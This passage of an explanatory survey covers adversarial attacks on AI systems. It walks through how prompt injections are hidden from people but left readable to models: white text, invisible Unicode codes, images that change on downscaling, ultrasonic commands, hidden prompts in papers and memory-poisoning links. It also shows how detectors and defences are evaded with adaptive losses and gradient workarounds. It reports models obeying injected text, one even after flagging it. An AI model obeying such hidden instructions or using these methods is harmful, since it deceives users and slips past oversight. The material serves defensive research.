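| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |

Diffusion attacks use an image generator to redraw parts of the picture. The subtlest of them, AdvPP, also made people less sure of the real photographs. People rated those photographs 0.59 on average, compared with 0.9 or more in four of the other experiments.

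In the results of Fazlija and colleagues, the attacks that succeeded more often against the model also tended to produce images that looked more altered, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the six attacks. This is evidence against their conclusion that an attack's success is unrelated to how well it escapes people's notice. Six attacks are too few to settle the question, but the pattern fits the usual conflict between strength and stealth. They also chose a hardened model to make the test demanding, and the attacks might have needed less obvious changes against an ordinary one.

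The last column of the table comes from a test of whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could replace the human participants. It reliably flagged the altered images of four attacks and gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. It did worst on AdvPP, which people also found hardest and would therefore most need help with. But Fazlija and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could rate nearly 3,000 images for about $5, while a full human study costs about £215.

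### Why image scores predict detection only partly

Attackers and defenders would not need these studies if a formula could predict what people notice. Liu and colleagues compared their detection rates with the scores from 24 candidate formulas. Some were the norms used to set perturbation budgets. Others came from image processing, such as PSNR, which is based on the average squared difference between two images, and SSIM, which compares their brightness, contrast and structure. Another, LPIPS, compares the representations that a neural network computes for the two images.

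The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a formula ranks the attacks in the same order as people do and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In this table, a positive number means that attacks the formula scored as further from the original tended to be easier for people to detect.

| Measure | Side by side | With references | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
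| l∞ norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The formulas match people's judgements fairly well when people can see the original, because people are then also comparing two images. Without the original, people judge whether the picture looks normal. One backdoor attack in the study, which applies an Instagram colour filter, had the largest average squared error of all the attacks. Participants detected it 98.6% of the time when the filtered photograph was shown beside the original. On its own, a filtered photograph looks like many others, and the detection rate dropped to between 33% and 39%.

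The type of attack also affects the results. Across all attacks, those that changed more pixels were slightly harder to detect, because patches alter few pixels but alter them drastically. Among noise attacks alone, those that changed more pixels were easier to detect (with references, the correlation was 0.74). The l2 norm also correlated strongly with detection in this group, at 0.75, but the l∞ norm barely did, at 0.05, because most of the noise attacks had the same cap of 8.

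Formulas can misjudge how noticeable a perturbation is even when they compare the altered image with the original. For *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected ratings from 60 observers for 10,586 pairs of clean and adversarial images, made with 12 attacks. PSNR was the best existing measure, but its correlation with the ratings stayed below 0.89. In one example, it gave a better score to a gradient-sign image that observers rated 0.33 out of 1 for stealth than to another that they rated 0.58. The researchers then trained a model on such ratings, and its scores correlated at about 0.98 with human ratings on their own dataset. The model needs the original image, so it is more useful to an attacker refining a perturbation than to a reviewer who has only the altered version.

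For unrestricted attacks, the formulas can be misleading. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight quality scores into a ranking that put Natural Color Fool first, even though people found that attack the most obvious. Several of the scores compare whole collections of images, and a collection can have realistic statistics even if each picture in it contains an absurd patch of red.

### Influence without noticing

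A perturbation can also influence people who do not notice it. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for less than a tenth of a second and made them choose between two labels. Perturbations designed to fool many vision models shifted people's choices towards the perturbation's target label.

The short display could have explained this, since people had no time to look properly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They took a picture of a vase, for instance, and made two altered copies, one that a model would classify as a cat and another as a truck. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the one the model would classify as a cat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Neither copy looked anything like a cat, and participants tended to feel that they were guessing.

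This suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that models rely on, which weakens the idea that such patterns mean nothing to human vision. It does not show that people misread the pictures as models do. Anyone asked to name the object would still have said "vase", so these images remain adversarial examples in the usual sense. The effect is a small bias, averaged over many forced choices between two nearly identical images, and we can infer little from it about whether perturbations could change what people believe or buy. A person whose choice shifts in this way has also not detected the attack.

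### Does an attack have to be invisible?

One objection to all these studies is that attackers do not need invisible changes. Their images only have to look plausible at a glance, and nobody looks at most data at all. The participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for them. In the side-by-side questionnaire of Liu and colleagues, nine pairs in ten contained an attack. A moderator or a radiographer has other things to look for and may go years without encountering an attack, so detection rates in ordinary work, which none of these studies measured, are probably lower.

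The time needed to inspect images also supports the reply. Participants with reference images took a median of 66 seconds for 20 images. At that speed, one person would need more than 1,200 hours to review the 1.35 million images of ImageNet. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images, someone would have to check about 67,000 false alarms. There is even less evidence for text. Phantom Transfer, a method of poisoning the text used for fine-tuning, has not been tested with human reviewers.

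But plausibility also has to be tested, and attacks often fail the test. Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether each altered image looked real, rather than asking them to compare it with the original. For all six attacks, people mostly said no. The Instagram filter did much better, though participants still flagged its images more often than clean ones. The reply is strongest where nobody looks, as with most training data. It is much weaker for a system that sends doubtful cases to a person, who may see that something is wrong with a picture perturbed with a budget of 8 or 16.

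Visibility also matters after a failure, when someone inspects the image. Redgrave and Czajka argue that operators can recover from a mistake they can explain, and that at a budget of 8 even untrained people can usually identify the cause. At a budget of 1, an investigator would see an ordinary photograph of a bird and might conclude that the model had simply made a mistake.

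## How are instructions hidden from people but left readable to a model?

A person and a model often receive different content from the same web page or PDF, whereas both receive the same pixels from a slightly perturbed photograph. A browser turns a page's code into text and pictures, and the person sees only the result. A language model may receive the code itself, or all the text that a program could extract from it, so an attacker can put an instruction in text that the browser never displays.

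Hiding instructions in this way is a form of indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, so that a language model follows them while doing another task, such as writing a summary for the user. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to how applications build a model's input. Many join the developer's instructions and the outside text into one passage, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. An injection can work without being hidden, but hiding it keeps people from noticing and stepping in. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

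### Text that the page does not show

The simplest method is white text on a white background. *PhantomLint* (2025) traces the idea to March 2023, when a researcher named Riedl added white text to his own web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to give false information about him. Page authors can also shrink text to almost nothing, move it off the screen or cover it with something else. These methods hide text only from people because they rely on the colours, sizes and positions that a browser applies, which a program that extracts the text usually discards. Other instructions sit in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with the page.

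Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 known phrases and variants. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Targeted searches of two other indexes raised the total to 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, and formatting hid most of the rest, bringing the hidden share to about 87%. That figure may be slightly too high because the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below the usual accessibility standard, and many people can read text that narrowly fails it.

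To see whether the injections worked, the researchers gave 13 models 100 of the pages in four forms and asked for a summary each time.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Produced no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

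Plain text was the riskiest form, probably because extraction removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so it looks like any other sentence on the page. Many HTML inputs were too long for the smaller models, which lowered the number of successful attacks, but leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. Extraction also drops headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections presumably never reached the model as plain text, and the rate for those that did may be higher than 3.9%.

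The matching defence is to compare the raw text with the rendered page and flag whatever a person could not see. Khodayari and colleagues did a version of this for their count, using a program that loaded each page in a browser and checked the colour, size and position of the suspicious text. They suggest using invisibility as a warning sign, but it cannot be the only one, because legitimate pages also contain hidden text, such as closed menus and picture descriptions for blind users. A warning from the model is not enough either, since in six runs a model pointed out the malicious instruction and still followed it.

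### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Some control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though some might show up in other programs. A model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, still processes invisible characters, so an attacker can use them as a code to spell out a message.

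The model also has to decode the message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid a wrong answer inside each of 30 trivia questions and collected 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models released before 2026. Models that had no hint about the encoding and could not run programs gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run programs, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the developer's instructions also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases, because the model wrote a short program to decode the message.

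An attacker who controls only a document cannot normally add that explanation to the developer's instructions, so the near-zero results are more realistic for a poisoned web page. Graves points out that some systems also take in tool descriptions written by outsiders, where an attacker could put the hint.

The defence here is character normalisation, which replaces or deletes unusual characters before the text reaches the model. It does not need to judge whether a message is malicious, because deleting the characters destroys the message. Graves recommends this defence but did not test it. He also warns against deleting every invisible character, since several Indian scripts and many emoji need them. A filter can instead look for the long, unnatural runs of them that a coded message requires.

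### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many applications shrink a picture before passing it to a model. If a picture goes from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. The crudest method copies just one of the 64. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can change 1.6% of the large picture, which is all the person sees, and determine everything in the small one the model receives. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for attacks of this general kind on vision-language models, using about 12 to 16 queries per attack, and describes the changes as imperceptible.

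Safer resizing averages all 64 pixels, so an attacker has to change many more of them. But it does not stop the attack in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The attack uses generated pictures of busy textures, such as leaves or woven cloth, with words built into the broad pattern of light and dark. At full size, the fine detail obscures the words. Averaging smooths the detail away and leaves the words visible.

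Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a model reported the words at 64 pixels but not at 512. Across four commercial models, 58.8% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 17.7% at 128 pixels and 5.6% at 336, so the attack seriously threatens only systems that shrink pictures drastically. The researchers do not claim that people would miss the words. When they put the pictures on web pages visited by two AI agents, the agents detected the hidden text much more often than with comparison images, but took a relevant harmful action only about 4% of the time, up from about 2%.

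In a separate test, averaging, blurring and compression barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68% with no defence and between 67% and 69% with them. A consistency check compared the text a model could read in the full picture with the text it could read in nine smaller versions, and rejected pictures in which new text kept appearing. This reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. An adaptive attack, trained for one round on examples that had slipped past the check, succeeded 42.5% of the time without the check and 15.0% with it. The check rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but with so small a sample the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 4%. The check also requires ten readings for every picture.

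Another option is to extract the words from a picture first and give them to the model as labelled text. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested this defence against instructions placed in images, and the best version also repeated the user's request. That version cut the attack success rate from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Applications could also show users the shrunken picture that the model received, which would at least give them a chance to spot the words.

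### Sounds that carry commands

A voice assistant receives a microphone's electrical signal, which software turns into a list of how much energy the sound has at each frequency. One kind of attack exploits the microphone. People cannot hear ultrasound, but many microphones respond to it, and their response includes a small part proportional to the square of the sound pressure. If a spoken command m(t) controls the strength of an ultrasonic tone cos(ωt), the square is

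[(1 + m(t)) · cos(ωt)]² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(2ωt)

The first term on the right contains m(t) at ordinary speech frequencies, so the recording includes a command that was inaudible in the room. A filter that removes ultrasound has to act before the signal reaches the part of the microphone circuit that distorts it, because after that the command is no longer ultrasonic.

The other kind works like the image perturbations in earlier sections. The attacker slightly alters a recording so that a person still hears the original speech or music, but the model's output follows the attacker's instruction. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on injecting instructions through both images and sounds. The difference between what the person hears and what the model processes arises inside the model, so a cleaner microphone is no defence. An assistant can show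 the user a transcript and ask for confirmation before acting, but this works only if the user reads the transcript and it matches the instruction the model will follow.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported 17 papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). The papers had authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or microscopic type, asked for a favourable review. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the journal *Nature* independently found 18 such papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) also counts 18, found by searching for known phrases. The lists probably overlap, so adding the totals would count some papers twice.

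Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss inserted hidden instructions into about 500 accepted papers and had a language model review them. Instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese changed scores and decisions substantially, while Arabic ones had little or no effect. Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hidden text, in ways that comparing a paper's rendered and raw text would not catch. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average.

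The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in 2025 with a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that called hidden requests for good reviews scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models. It compared authors who hide such requests to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. However, the statement accepted hidden text meant to detect AI reviewing.

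The next year, ICML's organisers used that method themselves. They hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a person would almost never use the right pair by chance. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every match.

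The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. They rejected 497 papers whose authors had nominated one of these people as a reviewer. They admit that the trap was easy to avoid and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It probably caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer.

In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, compared with 3.9% for injections from the web. The experiments differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably due to what the models were told to do. The hidden instruction asked for two extra phrases, which fit easily into a review. Many of the web injections told a model to drop its task and produce random numbers or nonsense, which is easier to recognise as an attack.

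A second large conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some reviewers noticed them. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that she saw the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. She called the method a poor mechanism that puts too much of the blame for peer review's problems on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends the method as feasible.

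### Instructions to remember a company

Many AI assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to those notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites and in emails. The button's label mentions only the summary, but its link opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. That request asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

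Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All came from real businesses, including a security vendor. Ready-made tools for creating the buttons are freely available. Users can see the full link by holding the pointer over the button, but someone who wants a quick summary has little reason to read it. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction. It says that some earlier attacks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot.

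Hidden text on a web page could do the same without a click. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a page with hidden text naming an official travel-support company. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. In laboratory tests, an attack called MINJA planted false records in agents' memories more than 95% of the time and changed their later behaviour more than 70% of the time. A later paper notes that the test conditions were idealised.

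The delay makes these attacks hard to trace, since the user has probably forgotten the page by the time the advice arrives. Forcepoint proposes storing the source of every memory and asking the user to confirm any memory that contradicts an older one. Most assistants already let users inspect and delete memories, though TechRadar points out that many users never look.

### How far to trust the counts

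Almost all these numbers count attempts found by searching for familiar wording. The web count by Khodayari and colleagues leaves out instructions inside images, most pages behind a login, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. It also misses injections that use unfamiliar phrases or most other languages. Researchers who hide an instruction in a scientific paper can remove it once the reviews are in. When an attack succeeds, the user may receive a normal-looking summary or a plausible recommendation and have no reason to report it.

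Searching for familiar phrases may also make injections look weaker than they are, because developers can train models to resist the same phrases. Graves found that adding an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions lowered obedience from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. Attackers who avoid the standard wording may do better against some models, and searches are less likely to find their injections.

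The raw totals can also make the problem look larger than it is. The 12,075 injections from Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases across the full collection. Many injections were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secret information.

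Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and found that most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The number of matches it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts, this could be a rise from a very small number. Most of the attacks it found were crude, and Google expects them to grow in scale and sophistication.

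Unlike the other investigators, ICML's organisers knew that every paper contained a hidden instruction, because they had planted the instructions themselves. They still cannot tell how many reviewers removed the hidden text before using a language model.

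## Can a second program catch adversarial inputs?

People miss the smallest perturbations, and nobody looks at most inputs. A second program, called a detector, can inspect every input and reject those that show signs of tampering. This seems easier than the model's own task, because the detector doesn't have to work out what an altered picture shows. Many detectors catch nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but most of the detectors that outside researchers tried failed when the researchers attacked the detector and the model together.

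### Three designs

The most direct design is a classifier trained to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. The developer runs an attack on the training images, labels the results "adversarial", and trains a network on both sets. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt two such detectors for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attack that ignores the detector probably leaves similar traces in every image, which a network can learn to recognise. The same designs did badly on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of clean images.

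Other detectors run statistical tests on a network's representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An attacker who wants a dog classified as a cat usually cares only about the final output, so the representations may be unlike those of any real cat. The detector measures how far they are from the representations of training images. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class normally varies little. The check on the iCub robot's vision system also looked for unusual representations.

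A third approach is to clean the input and compare the model's answers before and after. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes the best-known example, feature squeezing. This method simplifies an image, for instance by reducing the number of colours, and flags it if the answer changes. An attack that searches for the smallest change stops soon after the model's answer changes, so slight blurring can restore the original answer, while an ordinary photograph usually keeps its label when blurred. Carlini and Wagner found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours undid 80% of such minimal attacks on MNIST. An attacker who did not know about the blur had to aim for a more confident mistake to survive it, which took a change about three times as large.

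A detector can also succeed because of a quirk of the dataset. One method looked for unusual values along the directions in which real images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real images are almost always black and the attacks had changed some of them. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images using this method.

### Adding the detector to the attacker's loss

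The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds a term for its score:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (f(x′) + g(x′))

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one, while f and c are the same as in the original attack. The new term is

g(x′) = max(s(x′) − t, 0)

where s(x′) measures how suspicious the detector finds the image and t is the highest score the attacker will accept. While the score is above t, each step of gradient descent lowers it as well as pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Below t, the term is zero and the attacker spends no further effort on the detector.

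Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that measured how densely training images surrounded an input's representation. They set the threshold t at the median score of the training images, so a successful adversarial digit had to score as more typical than half of the real ones.

In tests of ten detectors from seven papers, attackers who knew the detector could evade every one. The table shows the average l2 norm of the change an attacker needed, first without the detector and then with it.

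| Detector | Images | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adversarial" as an extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate trained classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Classifier reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of representations | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Detectors that were neural networks were among the least effective, presumably because an attacker can fool a second network in the same way as the first. Blurring the input added no protection once the attacker treated the blur as another layer of the model.

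The last detector in the table was the hardest to evade. It ran the network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. When Carlini and Wagner first added the detector's score to the loss, it still caught 60% of their images and looked like a fairly strong defence. The score varied over such a wide range that no value of c worked well. They then removed the score from the loss and looked for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

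To evade this detector on CIFAR-10, an attacker needed a change about five times as large as without it. The change had an l2 norm of 1.1, compared with 1.74 for shifting every pixel value by 8 out of 255. Carlini and Wagner call the result imperceptible, but they did not test this on people.

Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who could not see inside the detector, but knew its type and trained a copy on different data. Against the extra-class detector, attacks computed on the copy succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than such transferred attacks needed against an unprotected model. Keeping the detector's weights secret therefore gave little protection. Keeping its existence secret might give more, but only until somebody works out why certain inputs are rejected.

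Combining detectors did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that small changes to an input could defeat both feature squeezing and an ensemble of detectors, and that the ensemble was not much harder to defeat than its individual members.

### Defences that hide the gradient

The attacks above need a useful gradient, and some defences seemed strong only because they removed it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). One was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and several others cleaned or transformed the input. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

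Each kind of obstacle needed its own remedy. A cleaning step such as rounding colours has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. But a cleaned image g(x) looks much like the original x, so the attacker can run the cleaning step normally and ignore it when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. When a defence transforms its input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. When a defence runs a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

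Under these attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences that did not hide their gradients trained the model on adversarial examples. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, the usual limit.

Cleaning methods still protect newer systems much less when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested these methods on AI agents that received altered images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Each figure comes from a small sample, but the drops are well beyond the margins of error.

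### Thirteen more defences

In 2017 hardly any new defence was tested with an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all were, but the tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and cut the accuracy of every one well below what its developers had reported. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, but did not drop any that proved hard to break. All the developers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

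The attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even the optimum might not have been an adversarial example. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This made the output change abruptly in response to small changes in the input, which disrupted gradient-based attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples.

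Tramèr and colleagues attacked several detectors without using the detector's score. They picked a real image from another class and altered the input image until its representation at an inner layer matched that of the real image. A detector that flags unusual representations is then unlikely to flag the altered image.

They argue that the published tests did not show that the thirteen defences add real robustness, but they accept that some versions of the underlying ideas might.

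### A good detector would give a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a better detector would avoid these failures. Anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose the detector gives every input either a label or a rejection. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The new classifier must always give a label, and it handles an input z as follows:

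1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that it does not reject, and output the label it gives to that image. If there is no such image, guess.

Take an image x with correct label y, and suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε. Let z be any altered version of x with d(x, z) ≤ ε/2, where d is the distance.

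If the detector gives z a label, the label must be y, because z is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects z, the search is certain to find an input that the detector does not reject, because the original image x is one and lies within ε/2 of z.

The search may find some other image z′ instead of x. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

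So z′ is also within ε of x. Since the detector does not reject z′, it must label z′ as y, and the classifier outputs y.

If the detector is robust at ε on an image, the classifier is therefore correct on that image under every change of up to ε/2. Its error rate under attacks of that size can be no higher than the detector's at ε. Engineers use the same argument to show that a code protecting messages from noise can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

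The classifier is an exact procedure, but its search would take far too long to run. With ε at 8 out of 255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings within ε/2, so the number of combinations can have more than 2,900 digits. No known shortcut works for deep networks in general.

A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. If z is within ε of a clean image x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives that halfway point the correct label, so the detector must either give z the same label or reject it. This detector is also slow, and it rejects clean images that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

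### Testing bold claims against the theorem

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a minimum accuracy under attack by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies at least 56% accuracy at an l2 distance of 4. If that is right, then by the theorem a slow classifier could reach 56% at a distance of 2, where the best existing classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

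The next table compares five of the claims with the best classifiers of the time. The detectors came from groups led by Miller, Lee, Li and Roth, and from Hendrycks and Gimpel.

| Detector | Images and distance | Accuracy claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller (2019) | CIFAR-10, l2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee (2018) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
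| Li (2019) | CIFAR-10, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond anything known, but none of the papers mentioned this. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the claims were wrong than that the developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. One paper reported good results on MNIST for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, and changes that large can turn a 3 into an 8.

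The weak point in the argument is that the implied classifier is slow. Perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, which would make a strong detector less surprising. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robustness, and his construction needs no extra data. Networks trained on adversarial examples can already resist every attack on their own training images from CIFAR-10 but do much worse on new images, which supports his reply but doesn't prove it.

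Being allowed to reject inputs seems to double the distance a defence can cover. Certified defences, which have a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. This improvement is useful but far smaller than what was claimed for many detectors.

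The check can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. The claim for the detector by Roth's group passed because it was weaker than the best classifier implied, yet Tramèr and colleagues had broken that detector in 2020, along with twelve other defences. The theorem also requires a measure of distance between images that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for patches, the size of the altered area, does not, so the proof does not cover patch detectors.

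### Defences for language models

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

Later results are more mixed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts prompt injections to each defence, tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Four became weaker against the adapted attacks and one remained effective. Limits built into the surrounding system were among the more effective protections. *APEX* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against a newer defence for AI agents in its developers' own adaptive tests on two benchmarks. The developers left AutoDojo out of those tests because it had hardly improved on the original attacks when they tried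 it in another setting. They acknowledge that stronger attacks are needed, so the result is promising but still needs to be checked against them.

### Automating the attacker

Most defences will never be tested properly if each needs its own expert attacker. For image classifiers, a standard minimum test is AutoAttack, a suite that needs no manual tuning. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses, so that a flaw in one loss is less likely to hide an adversarial example. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the nearest input that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square, uses the model's output scores instead of gradients, which helps against defences that hide their gradients.

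AutoAttack can reveal that a classifier is weak, but its four attacks are fixed in advance, so an unusual defence can withstand all of them and still be weak. The standard version does not include a detector's score in the loss, so catching AutoAttack's images does not show that a detector can catch images made to evade it.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Some of the same researchers later helped measure how well AI agents could carry out such attacks, in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, picked 211, and got the code from 46 to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches people to break them.

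An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and may also receive the paper. It must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
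| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores, the newest available, come from the final version of the paper, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025. The models tested are several generations old, so current agents would probably break many more.

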